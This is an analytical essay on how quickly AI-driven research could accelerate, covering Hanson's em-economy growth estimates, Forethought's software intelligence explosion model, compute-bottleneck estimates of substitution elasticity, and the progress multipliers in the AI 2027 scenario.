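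Hanson put x at 68% for 1995, which gives growth of 2% a year. The formula gives 13% when x is 90% and 157% when x is 99%, so growth stays moderate until x is close to 100%. If the historical rise in x continues, x will get that close around 2150. Bostrom objected that this trend rested on only three data points, apart from one that Hanson called very crude, and Hanson did not defend the trend. The paper gives no doubling time for the fast-growing economy.

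Its more important conclusion is that a new technology can cause explosive growth only if it raises the return on the worst project that anyone still thinks is worth funding. To do that, it has to improve almost every kind of production. Free electricity generation, for example, would have only a minor effect at first, because most of the price of electricity covers delivery.

Machines that can do any human job might be useful enough, since almost everything takes labour. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out the effect in a paper he first announced in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. In his simplest model, the economy's steady growth rate is

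(a + αh + γc)/(1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%, which halves them every two years). The Greek letters measure how much output depends on human labour (α = 0.25), ordinary capital (β = 0.5) and computers (γ = 0.02). These numbers give growth of 4.3% a year.

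When machines take over human jobs, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. The top of the fraction rises because much more of the economy then depends on something that gets 35% cheaper every year. The bottom falls by about half because the economy can now make more of nearly everything it needs, including workers. Together, these changes raise growth to 45% a year.

| Assumptions | Time for the economy to double |
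|---|---|
| Humans do the jobs that need intelligence | 16 years |
| Machines take over all human jobs | 18 months |
| As above, but some jobs stay exclusively human (α = 0.05) | 27 months |
| Machines take over all jobs, and every input counts for 20% more | under 6 months |

The model does not include the machines' thinking speed. It assumes that computer prices halve every two calendar years no matter who does the research, the same assumption Yudkowsky attacked in Kurzweil's forecasts.

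Hanson chose this assumption to be conservative. He also tried a version in which technology improves as the economy gains production experience. In that version, moving just 0.01 of labour's 0.25 to machines was enough to make growth accelerate continually. The steady growth in his main model is therefore partly a result of leaving out this effect of experience on technology.

### Eighty subjective years per doubling

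Hanson's later estimates are faster, with the economy doubling every few weeks in *The Age of Em*. He bases this on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and on past jumps in economic growth. *Brain Emulation Economies*, his 2015 article in Angle Journal, puts the doubling time of the world economy at about 250,000 years when people foraged, 1,000 years when they farmed, and 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of about 67. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks, though two past jumps are weak evidence for a third.

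Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports the book's baseline as one doubling a month, and Hanson gives the typical em speed as 1,000 times human speed in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. At that speed, an em lives through 1,000 subjective months, or about 83 subjective years, per doubling. In the book, Hanson places the typical speed only within a factor of four of 1,000, so the range is about 21 to 333 subjective years.

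One doubling takes about as long as a career because Hanson expects ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a subjective century or more into that time, so that what they learn when young stays useful. If the economy doubled every week, employers would have a reason to buy faster ems, and a doubling might still last about as long as a career. The figure of 83 years therefore depends on both his estimate of growth and his view of what employers would want.

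This economy grows about four-thousandfold in a calendar year, but only about 0.8% per subjective year for kilo-ems. Our economy, which doubles every 15 years, grows by nearly 5% a year. The kilo-ems' economy would have to double every five and a half calendar days to match that rate in subjective time, and about every nine hours to double each subjective year.

The doubling claim is about computing power, though, which improves faster than the economy as a whole. If computer prices halve every two years while the economy doubles every fifteen, and this ratio still holds among ems, prices would halve about every four days, or every 11 subjective years. This is still much slower than the two subjective years in Yudkowsky's series, and Hanson expected computer hardware to lose some of its lead over other technologies.

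In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson argues that the speed of a change matters only relative to the speed of other things. A cancer that grows ten times as fast is less of a threat if the search for a cure goes a hundred times as fast. By that standard, ems would have plenty of time to adjust to their economy's growth, but humans would not. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two, which is one or two thousand subjective years for a kilo-em.

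The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), points out that even if the risk of a violent conflict with humans is small in each generation of ems, many generations fit into one human lifetime, so the risk accumulates. With a 1% risk per generation and 25 subjective years to a generation, the risk over a two-year era would be about 55%.

### Growth needs more than thinking time

Hanson says in *The Age of Em* that faster minds alone "should not much increase growth". He had made a similar argument on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). He pointed out that economic growth sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster over the twentieth century without speeding up growth much. Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total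 brainpower to make a difference. That is a reasonable answer to the point about computers, and the point about brains shows only that growth can speed up without faster minds.

The em economy grows quickly mainly because factories can make workers. Farmers could add people and tools but ran short of good land. Industrial economies can add machines quickly but have to wait for skilled workers to grow up. In an em economy, factories can produce workers as quickly as they produce machines, so the economy can keep growing quickly without waiting for better technology.

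That makes manufacturing time crucial, but Hanson's 1998 model assumes that new machines can be used immediately. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow eightfold during the three months a wafer of advanced chips now spends in the factory.

Caplan thinks political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will prevent the economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year. Caplan names none in his post, but chip factories, which take years to build, are a plausible one in the early stages. Yudkowsky's own answer relied on molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built.

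In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson considers a case much closer to a speed explosion, in which someone runs a million em researchers, each a hundred times as productive as the average AI researcher and a million times as fast. Together they would do research a hundred billion times as fast as the thousand or so people who had been working on AI at any one time, so three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

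Hanson answers that these ems would cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He adds that research progress seems to rise only with the square root of the number of researchers. The cost argument is much stronger. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, so three centuries of research would still take only a little over eight hours. The square root also describes the effect of adding researchers, not of speeding them up.

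Hanson argues more broadly that most innovation happens outside formal research. Businesses learn by making and selling things, and progress in one field often depends on progress in others. A group of very fast thinkers would soon run out of things they could work out alone and have to wait for everyone else. As evidence, he says countries that spend more on formal research don't grow much faster, though he acknowledges that studies disagree.

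This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy could double every subjective year, but a weaker reason to doubt that one technology could, because a single technology may need far fewer inputs. Software mainly needs people to write it and computers to test it on, while chips need mines, factories and power stations. Hanson accepts that ems could speed up any field that does not depend much on physical processes, but he replies that they would speed up many such fields at once, so AI would not pull far ahead of the rest. However, a takeoff only requires AI research to move quickly in calendar time, even if other fields keep pace.

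Several later economists and forecasters treat the two kinds of growth separately. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models of AI distinguishes those in which AI helps produce goods from those in which it also helps produce knowledge, which speeds growth further. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth in physical industry will take off after AI research does and will be slower, though physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

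Hanson's forecast for AI shows the problem with tying one technology to the whole economy. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI built by ordinary methods would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and that ems would arrive first. He converted three centuries into twenty doublings of the world economy. The economy has not doubled since his book came out, yet language models can already do a wide range of skilled work. Nobody has emulated a human brain.

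## The software version: more work from the same chips

Hanson expected factories to produce new workers. With language models, a developer can add workers without a factory by installing better software on machines it already owns. In the current form of the doubling argument, AIs doing research make their own software more efficient. The same chips then supply more researcher-years in each calendar year, with no three-month wait for new wafers, so the next improvement comes sooner.

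AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on language models, is a small existing example. It found better algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Halving the training time would take about seventy improvements of that size.

### Copies, speed or better models

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, so it doubles if programmers halve the computation a task needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the term to the computation used to develop AI systems, while Whitfill and Wu apply it to running finished ones. Improving the efficiency of one does not necessarily improve the efficiency of the other by the same amount.

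If a model needs half as much computation to run as before, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips, but work that has to be done in order takes just as long.

The same gain is harder to turn into faster thought, because a single train of thought speeds up only if the improvement shortens the sequence of calculations behind each token or the time each calculation takes.

If training a given model takes half the computation it used to, a developer can train it for less money or train a larger, better model for the old price. OpenAI has done both. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was a more capable successor. Developers are usually more excited by more capable models, which suggests that they value capability more than savings.

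*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into an economic model. Efficiency gives more AI research work per unit of computation, while capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one makes up poorly for a shortage on another. Suppose humans still have to do 5% of the tasks. If they work only on those, each gets 20 times as much human effort as before. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, it can then go at most 20 times as fast. Running more copies of the AI would not raise that limit, but a model capable enough to halve the human share would double it.

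### Forethought's model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, avoids this ceiling by supposing that AI can already do every task in AI research. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) holds the amount of hardware fixed from that point and examines whether software progress would keep accelerating.

In the simplest version, identical AIs write papers, and enough papers double the AIs' efficiency. One AI writes a paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The third takes four and a half papers, which four AIs write in a little over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings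 would fit within eight months of the start.

If the number of papers triples each time instead, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the number exactly doubles, the pace stays constant. This is the same threshold as for chips, r = 1, and each doubling again takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

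| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Limit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (constant D) | 0.5 times | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 | about 9 |
| 1 | the same | 10 | none |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 | none |

The top row is Yudkowsky's series, in which D is constant because ideas never get harder to find. With any finite r, ideas do get harder to find, so constant D is the extreme case. Real research could go faster only if ideas became easier to find even as the easy ones ran out.

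At first, an accelerating process looks much like one that is slowing down. If the first doubling takes a month, three doublings take 2.7 months at r = 1.2 and 3.6 months at r = 0.8. The gap is obvious by the tenth doubling, which comes after about six months at r = 1.2 and about two years at r = 0.8.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, Forethought calculates that software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly estimated that AI was improving about 64-fold a year in early 2025, counting better hardware and higher spending as well as software.

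The one-month figure is a guess. Forethought put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and supposed that a huge new workforce would shorten it. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running it, so in 2025 the chips that trained one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AIs to match human researchers might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, and the first doubling would take longer.

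### Estimates of r for software

Estimating r requires two growth rates, one for the software and one for the research effort behind it. For language models, Forethought relied on an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months, roughly midway between the two.

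A more recent figure is closer to the slower estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, which means efficiency doubled every nine months.

Research effort is harder to measure, so most estimates of r come from other kinds of software. Epoch AI uses the formula

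growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

where A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and θ sets the overall pace. The returns parameter r is λ/β. If AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, which means r above 1.

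| What improved | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Number of authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Number of authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Number of authors | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Number of authors | 3.5 |

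Epoch AI trusts the chess figure most, because Stockfish's developers measure how much each change improves the program and record every test. That figure has a standard error of 0.15 and is just over one standard error below the threshold. For the other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement, in effect a single data point each. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4.

The chess figure has its own weakness here. Developers test Stockfish by having computers play games, so the figure relates progress to the number of experiments, not the amount of thinking. It is little help in estimating what more thinking would achieve with the same number of tests.

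Forethought's estimate starts from the same Epoch AI results, so it is not independent evidence. Forethought raises those results by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Its best guess is 1 to 4. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is mostly judgement. Because the estimate depends on effort as well as output, the first adjustment is too large if the number of people working on post-training methods grew faster than the rest of the field.

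Forethought lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because all the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing quickly. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take a little over three months at the top of that range and 85 years at the bottom. Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at between 30% and 60%.

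### Experiments need chips too

The main objection to the software version is that thinking is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to test each idea by training models with and without it. Those experiments need computation, and extra thinking may not replace it. If a laboratory doubles its number of AI researchers but not its chips, each researcher gets half as many experiments. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for testing ideas.

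*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts approximate numbers on this for AI laboratories. Software efficiency grows about threefold a year, while research staff grow about 2.3-fold and computation for research about 3.7-fold. If staff growth explained all of the efficiency gains, r would be about 1.3. But if computation accounts for two-thirds of the research input, doubling the number of researchers on fixed hardware raises the research rate by only 26%. Each doubling of efficiency would also take about twice as much research as the last, so it would take about 1.6 times as long and progress would slow.

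The two-thirds weight determines the outcome, and it assumes a moderate degree of substitution between thinking and computation. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computation. Below 1, computation limits how far research can go however much thinking there is, and at zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions.

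Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how strongly laboratories increased computation per employee as it became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. In their first specification, which counts raw computation, σ is 2.58. At that value, thinking and computation are good substitutes, and an explosion needs only r above 1.

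Their second specification counts experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest models. Because those models kept growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, so that even a fixed team of humans would make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

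We cannot tell from the data which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the second specification cannot show how laboratories respond when those experiments need more computation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong.

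The first result is also less certain than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in a different way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

A σ just below 1 can rule out endless acceleration and still allow a few very fast years. Suppose thinking and computation count equally at the start. With σ at 0.5, unlimited thinking could only double the pace of research. With σ at 0.9, the ceiling is about 500 times the starting pace, and a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds research up about 17-fold.

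### Ways around the shortage

Forethought first replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms improved enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This reply works only if researchers can still learn from small models. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, an efficiency gain does not change how many frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run, because the laboratory also uses the gain to train a larger frontier model. Forethought partly agrees, accepting that researchers working on a far more advanced model may learn little from one the size of GPT-3.

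Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed thousandfold reduction in computation doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it applies equally to every experiment. To keep the process accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating.

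The same problem affects Forethought's suggestion that abundant thinking would improve the experiments. AI researchers could check every design for errors, choose the most promising tests, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. Human laboratories surely waste some of their computation, so the initial gain could be large, but there would be no more to gain this way once that waste was eliminated.

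Some research needs little computation, such as work on prompting or on scaffolding, the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Forethought adds that AIs short of hardware might abandon today's machine learning for methods that depend more on design and less on experiment. It is hard to say how likely this is, because for decades the methods that used the most computation have tended to perform best. Forethought points out that computation was growing much faster than the number of researchers during that period, and the opposite would be true here.

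Each increase in computing power has let researchers try algorithms that were useless on smaller machines, so some past progress may have come from picking the easiest ideas at each new scale. Fixed hardware would end that source of progress, even if each experiment used less computing power.

Past data can't separate these effects well, because staff, computation and efficiency all grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. Such a trial would test these effects directly instead of relying on hints from the 27 observations, though it would still involve human researchers.

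### Training time

An improvement to a model's training helps only after the next model has finished training, which takes several months for the largest models. If each generation took two months and brought one doubling, training time would limit progress to one doubling every two months, much as slow factories limit chip designers.

Developers can use part of an efficiency gain to shorten training instead of improving the model. With a thirtyfold gain, they could make the run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. But shortening a run by a quarter uses up about 40% of a doubling in efficiency, so the models improve more slowly.

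Forethought cites a separate model by its researcher Tom Davidson, in which the need to retrain makes the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. Developers can also make some improvements without a long training run, by refining an existing model or its scaffolding. Training time therefore seems likely to slow progress rather than stop it, provided the efficiency gains are large enough to allow shorter runs.

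### The loss from parallel work

Most efficiency gains produce more copies, and extra copies duplicate effort and wait for one another's results. This loss matters most at the start. Under the square-root rule that Hanson suggested for adding researchers, a workforce 1,000 times larger does research about 32 times faster.

The effect on later doublings is milder than this suggests, because estimates of r come from human communities that already had the same loss. At r = 1.2, the square-root rule makes each doubling take about 94% as long as the last, instead of 89%. There is still a limit point, but it moves from about 9 times the length of the first doubling to about 18 times. At r = 0.8, the rule also makes the slowdown gentler, with each doubling taking 9% longer than the last instead of 19%.

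Forethought expects AIs to waste less effort than people, because they can copy a skilled AI researcher exactly and share databases. If the square-root rule held for humans, and AIs avoided the loss completely, a measured r of 1.2 would become 2.4 for AIs. That is an upper bound, because even perfectly coordinated AIs cannot start a step before finishing the steps it depends on.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

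Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain acceleration before AI could do all of the research. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In their basic model, past progress changes how hard the next improvement is to find and produces more capable AI to help find it. If these two effects together mean that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the yearly amount of improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or computation.

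One estimate measures capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. By this estimate, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on self-reported productivity. They also see evidence that the gain per point has been rising. Their result applies to laboratories where humans still do part of the work, so it does not contradict Forethought's estimate for the period after full automation. It is evidence against the view that runaway software progress had already begun.

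### How fast and how far

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up that Forethought published in August 2025, estimates how much software improvements would speed up AI progress once AI can do all AI research. It puts the chance that they would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year at about 60%. The chance of compressing more than ten years is about 20%. The simulations behind these figures draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

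How far the process goes depends on how much software can improve on fixed hardware, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Forethought interviewed people about how efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, asked how large they thought the gains would be, and had reviewers check the results. In the comments on the paper, its author agreed that the limits are much more uncertain than the simulations allow for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

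The human brain gives a rough lower bound on how much software could improve. Forethought puts the computation in a brain's first thirty years at about 10^24 operations, and in early 2025 developers were training the largest models with close to a hundred times as much. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would therefore take between six and seven doublings. If the first doubling took a month, all of them would take about five months at r = 1.2 and about eleven at r = 0.8. So if software could not become more efficient than the brain, whether r is above 1 would change the date of reaching that limit by about half a year. The difference would be large only if software could go well beyond the brain's efficiency.

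## Scenarios in which a year of thinking passes in a week

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known recent forecast to use subjective time. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that uses its AIs to do AI research. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Among the copies "a year passes every week", and the company also makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week.

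One subjective year therefore brings one ordinary year of progress, much as Yudkowsky assumes in his series. But the two figures of fifty match largely by chance, because the forecasters reached the second by multiplying several advantages, including speed, and then allowing for a severe shortage of computing power.

### Fifteen million researcher-years

In a calendar year, 300,000 copies working at 50 times human speed supply 15 million researcher-years. If anything, this understates their output, because in the story each copy would be better at AI research than any person even at human speed.

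*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the documents behind the scenario, defines a superhuman AI researcher partly by a company's ability to run 30 copies for every human researcher. It equates OpenBrain's AI workforce at that stage with 50,000 such researchers, which implies a human staff of about 1,700. Fifteen million researcher-years is about 9,000 times what that staff could do in a year, yet progress speeds up only 50-fold. Even the square-root rule that Hanson suggested for adding researchers would give a speedup of about 95-fold.

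The 50 is a progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. It accounts for the time experiments take to run, but it covers only algorithms, which the forecasters credit with about half of recent AI progress. In the story, the AIs do not speed up the other half, which comes from using more computing power. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall AI progress is therefore only about five times as fast as normal.

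A multiplier of 50 also does not guarantee 50 times as many doublings. In an example from AI Futures Project, a training cost that has been halving every year would halve every 3.65 days with a multiplier of 100. But it would perhaps halve only five to ten times before progress levelled off, because the AIs would reach the same diminishing returns as human researchers, only sooner.

### Where the other years go

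According to the scenario, the main shortage is computing power for experiments, which critics also raise as an objection to a software explosion. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that 6% of the company's computing power in the third quarter of 2027 is equivalent to 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies a total of about 13 million. If a quarter of these run experiments, as in the scenario's June chapter, each researcher-year of thought comes with less than three months' use of one chip. A human staff of 1,700 with the same chips would have about 2,000 each for the whole year.

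Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect in steps, starting from a laboratory whose staff all work 30 times as fast.

| Change to the laboratory | Effect on the pace of software research |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast, with the same chips | 7 times |
| There are also 30 times as many researchers | 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
| The copies share the same blind spots | 0.28 to 0.95 times |
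| All four together | about 26 times |

The 7 in the first row comes from a survey of only six AI safety researchers. Someone who works 30 times as fast on the same chips has a thirtieth of the computing power for each year of thought. The researchers had estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and their median answer was 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more computation, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. If they had kept the 60% and extrapolated it as a power law, the answer would have been about 14.

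They checked the total against a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how fast AI would progress if each person at the company had 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Doubling the average to count only software, and multiplying by 2.5 for the quality of the researchers, gave about 24.

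The estimates of 26 and 24 agree partly because both include the same 2.5. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses about improvements such as better debugging and smaller experiments, gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected that figure because it felt too high, and settled on 25. They were probably right that multiplying many optimistic guesses exaggerates the total, but choosing among methods that give 24, 26 and 417 is still mostly a matter of judgement.

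The scenario's multiplier is 50 in September because Agent-4 has by then passed the best human researchers, and it reaches 2,000 by the end of the year. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* illustrates how a speed-up of about that size could arise without more chips. The AIs would have to choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that had been wasting half of the experiments, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these gains would be remarkable, and together they multiply to 2,500.

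### The doubling claim inside the scenario

D, the number of subjective years per doubling, varies a lot in this scenario. We can calculate it by assuming that software efficiency would double every six months with human researchers alone, as Forethought estimates, and ignoring diminishing returns.

| Month in the story | Thinking speed | Progress multiplier | Subjective time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
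| March 2027 | 30 times human | 4 | almost 4 years |
| September 2027 | 50 times human | 50 | 6 months |
| December 2027 | 50 times human | 2,000 | under 5 days |

In March, the AIs are superb programmers but still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. They waste most of their extra speed waiting for results and decisions. Between September and December, their thinking speed stays the same, but the multiplier rises 40-fold, mostly because they become better researchers. The scenario therefore starts more slowly than a constant D of two years would imply and ends much faster. Faster thought contributes little to the final burst, which is an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense.

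The evidence for the rise in quality is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. About half of that ratio, 3.25 times, came from better choice of experiments, a skill they call research taste. They then assumed that AIs could eventually beat the best humans at this skill alone by a factor of at least 1,000, because they see no sharply diminishing returns at the top of the human range. That is some evidence that AIs could do better than people, but very little evidence for a factor of 1,000.

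The final burst shortens takeoff a great deal. By the middle estimates, humans working alone on fixed hardware would need 4 years to get from superhuman programmers to superhuman researchers, 19 more to reach AIs vastly better at research than any person, and another 95 to reach AIs vastly better than people at everything. A constant multiplier of 50 would compress those 118 years of work into about two years and four months, but takeoff in the story lasts nine months. The estimates are extremely uncertain, and the 80% range for the last step alone is 2.4 years to a million years.

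### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted much slower progress from similar AIs. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes millions of copies of an AI that take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even a million copies working at 10 times human speed would do ten million researcher-years of work each year, not far short of Agent-4's total. Yet Amodei, as quoted in Lockwood's *From Machines of Loving Grace*, expected them to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold compression.

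Amodei listed several things that faster thought does not speed up. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, which limits how fast experiments on them can run. Some questions cannot be answered without data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow the use of new discoveries. Physical laws set limits that thought cannot remove. He expected intelligent systems to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually.

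Amodei was also open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". These views are consistent if research needs a minimum number of experiments done one after another, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten is the same average rate as 100 in one. Ten rounds of six months each take five years however fast anyone thinks, but a laboratory that can run thousands of experiments in each round may learn an enormous amount in that time.

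The two forecasts' numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasts are about different kinds of research. Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of the scenario's text, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI research inside a data centre avoids regulation and most physical bottlenecks, such as the time needed to build factories. An AI company can finish a small training experiment in a day, while a biologist may wait months for mice to age.

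The disagreement is greater over what happens next. If AI research produced far more capable minds within a year, those minds would take over the biology research, and a forecast based on today's cleverest people thinking faster would underestimate progress. They would still have to wait for experiments on mice, although they might need fewer mice.

### The slow company

Most people find it hard to imagine a laboratory 50 times as fast as today's, so in 2025 Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested imagining a slower one instead. They argued that if a laboratory with fewer and slower researchers, but the same total computation, would make much less progress, then one with more and faster researchers should make much more.

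The argument applies to the 7-fold gain in Kokotajlo and Lifland's first step as follows. A laboratory whose staff thought 30 times more slowly than people do now, while its chips ran at full speed, would do about twelve days' worth of thinking in a year. If thinking 30 times as fast makes research 7 times as fast, then by symmetry thinking at a thirtieth of the speed should make it a seventh as fast. The laboratory would then make about seven weeks' normal progress in a year. Many people would probably guess that it would make less. Someone who believes that thinking 30 times as fast would make research only 1.5 times as fast has to believe that the slow laboratory would still make two-thirds of its normal progress, which is very hard to accept.

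That makes the thought experiment good at exposing inconsistent beliefs, but the reversal itself is risky. Whether it works depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computation. If the two count equally at the start, changing the speed of thought 50-fold has these effects:

| σ | Progress with thinking 50 times slower | Progress with thinking 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
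| 0.5 | 4% of normal | 2 times normal |
| 1 | 14% of normal | 7 times normal |
| 2 | 33% of normal | 16 times normal |

The two effects mirror each other only when σ is 1. In this table, the laboratory that loses most from slow thinking also gains least from fast thinking, because when research needs thought and computation together, a shortage of thought slows it severely while a surplus helps little. The thought experiment cannot show whether a large loss at the slow company occurs because thinking is very important, which would support a large gain from speed, or because nothing else can replace it, which would not.

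The six AI safety researchers also gave asymmetric answers about computing power. They said a tenth as much would have made them 40% slower, but ten times as much only 18% faster. Symmetric answers would have put the gain at 67%. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoided this problem in their own estimate by using the answer about having less, because faster workers have less computing power per year of thought.

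Waiting times also differ between the two companies. In the scenario, a large part of the company's main cluster takes about three weeks to train Agent-4's new design. That is nearly three years for a researcher at 50 times human speed and about ten hours for someone 50 times slower than a human. The slow company therefore almost never waits for a training run, while the fast one spends much of its subjective time waiting unless it has other useful work.

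### Words per second

The scenario's thinking speeds are estimates of how quickly chips will produce text. Human thinking speed is set at ten words a second in its charts, so 50 times human speed is 500 words a second. The multiple depends on this choice of baseline. The same machine would be 500 times as fast as a typist who produces one word a second.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected each copy to produce about 400 tokens a second on 2027 chips. The scenario equates this with 30 times human speed, which is right if a token averages three-quarters of a word. At two-fifths of a word per token, the rate used earlier for the A100 chip, the factor would be 16.

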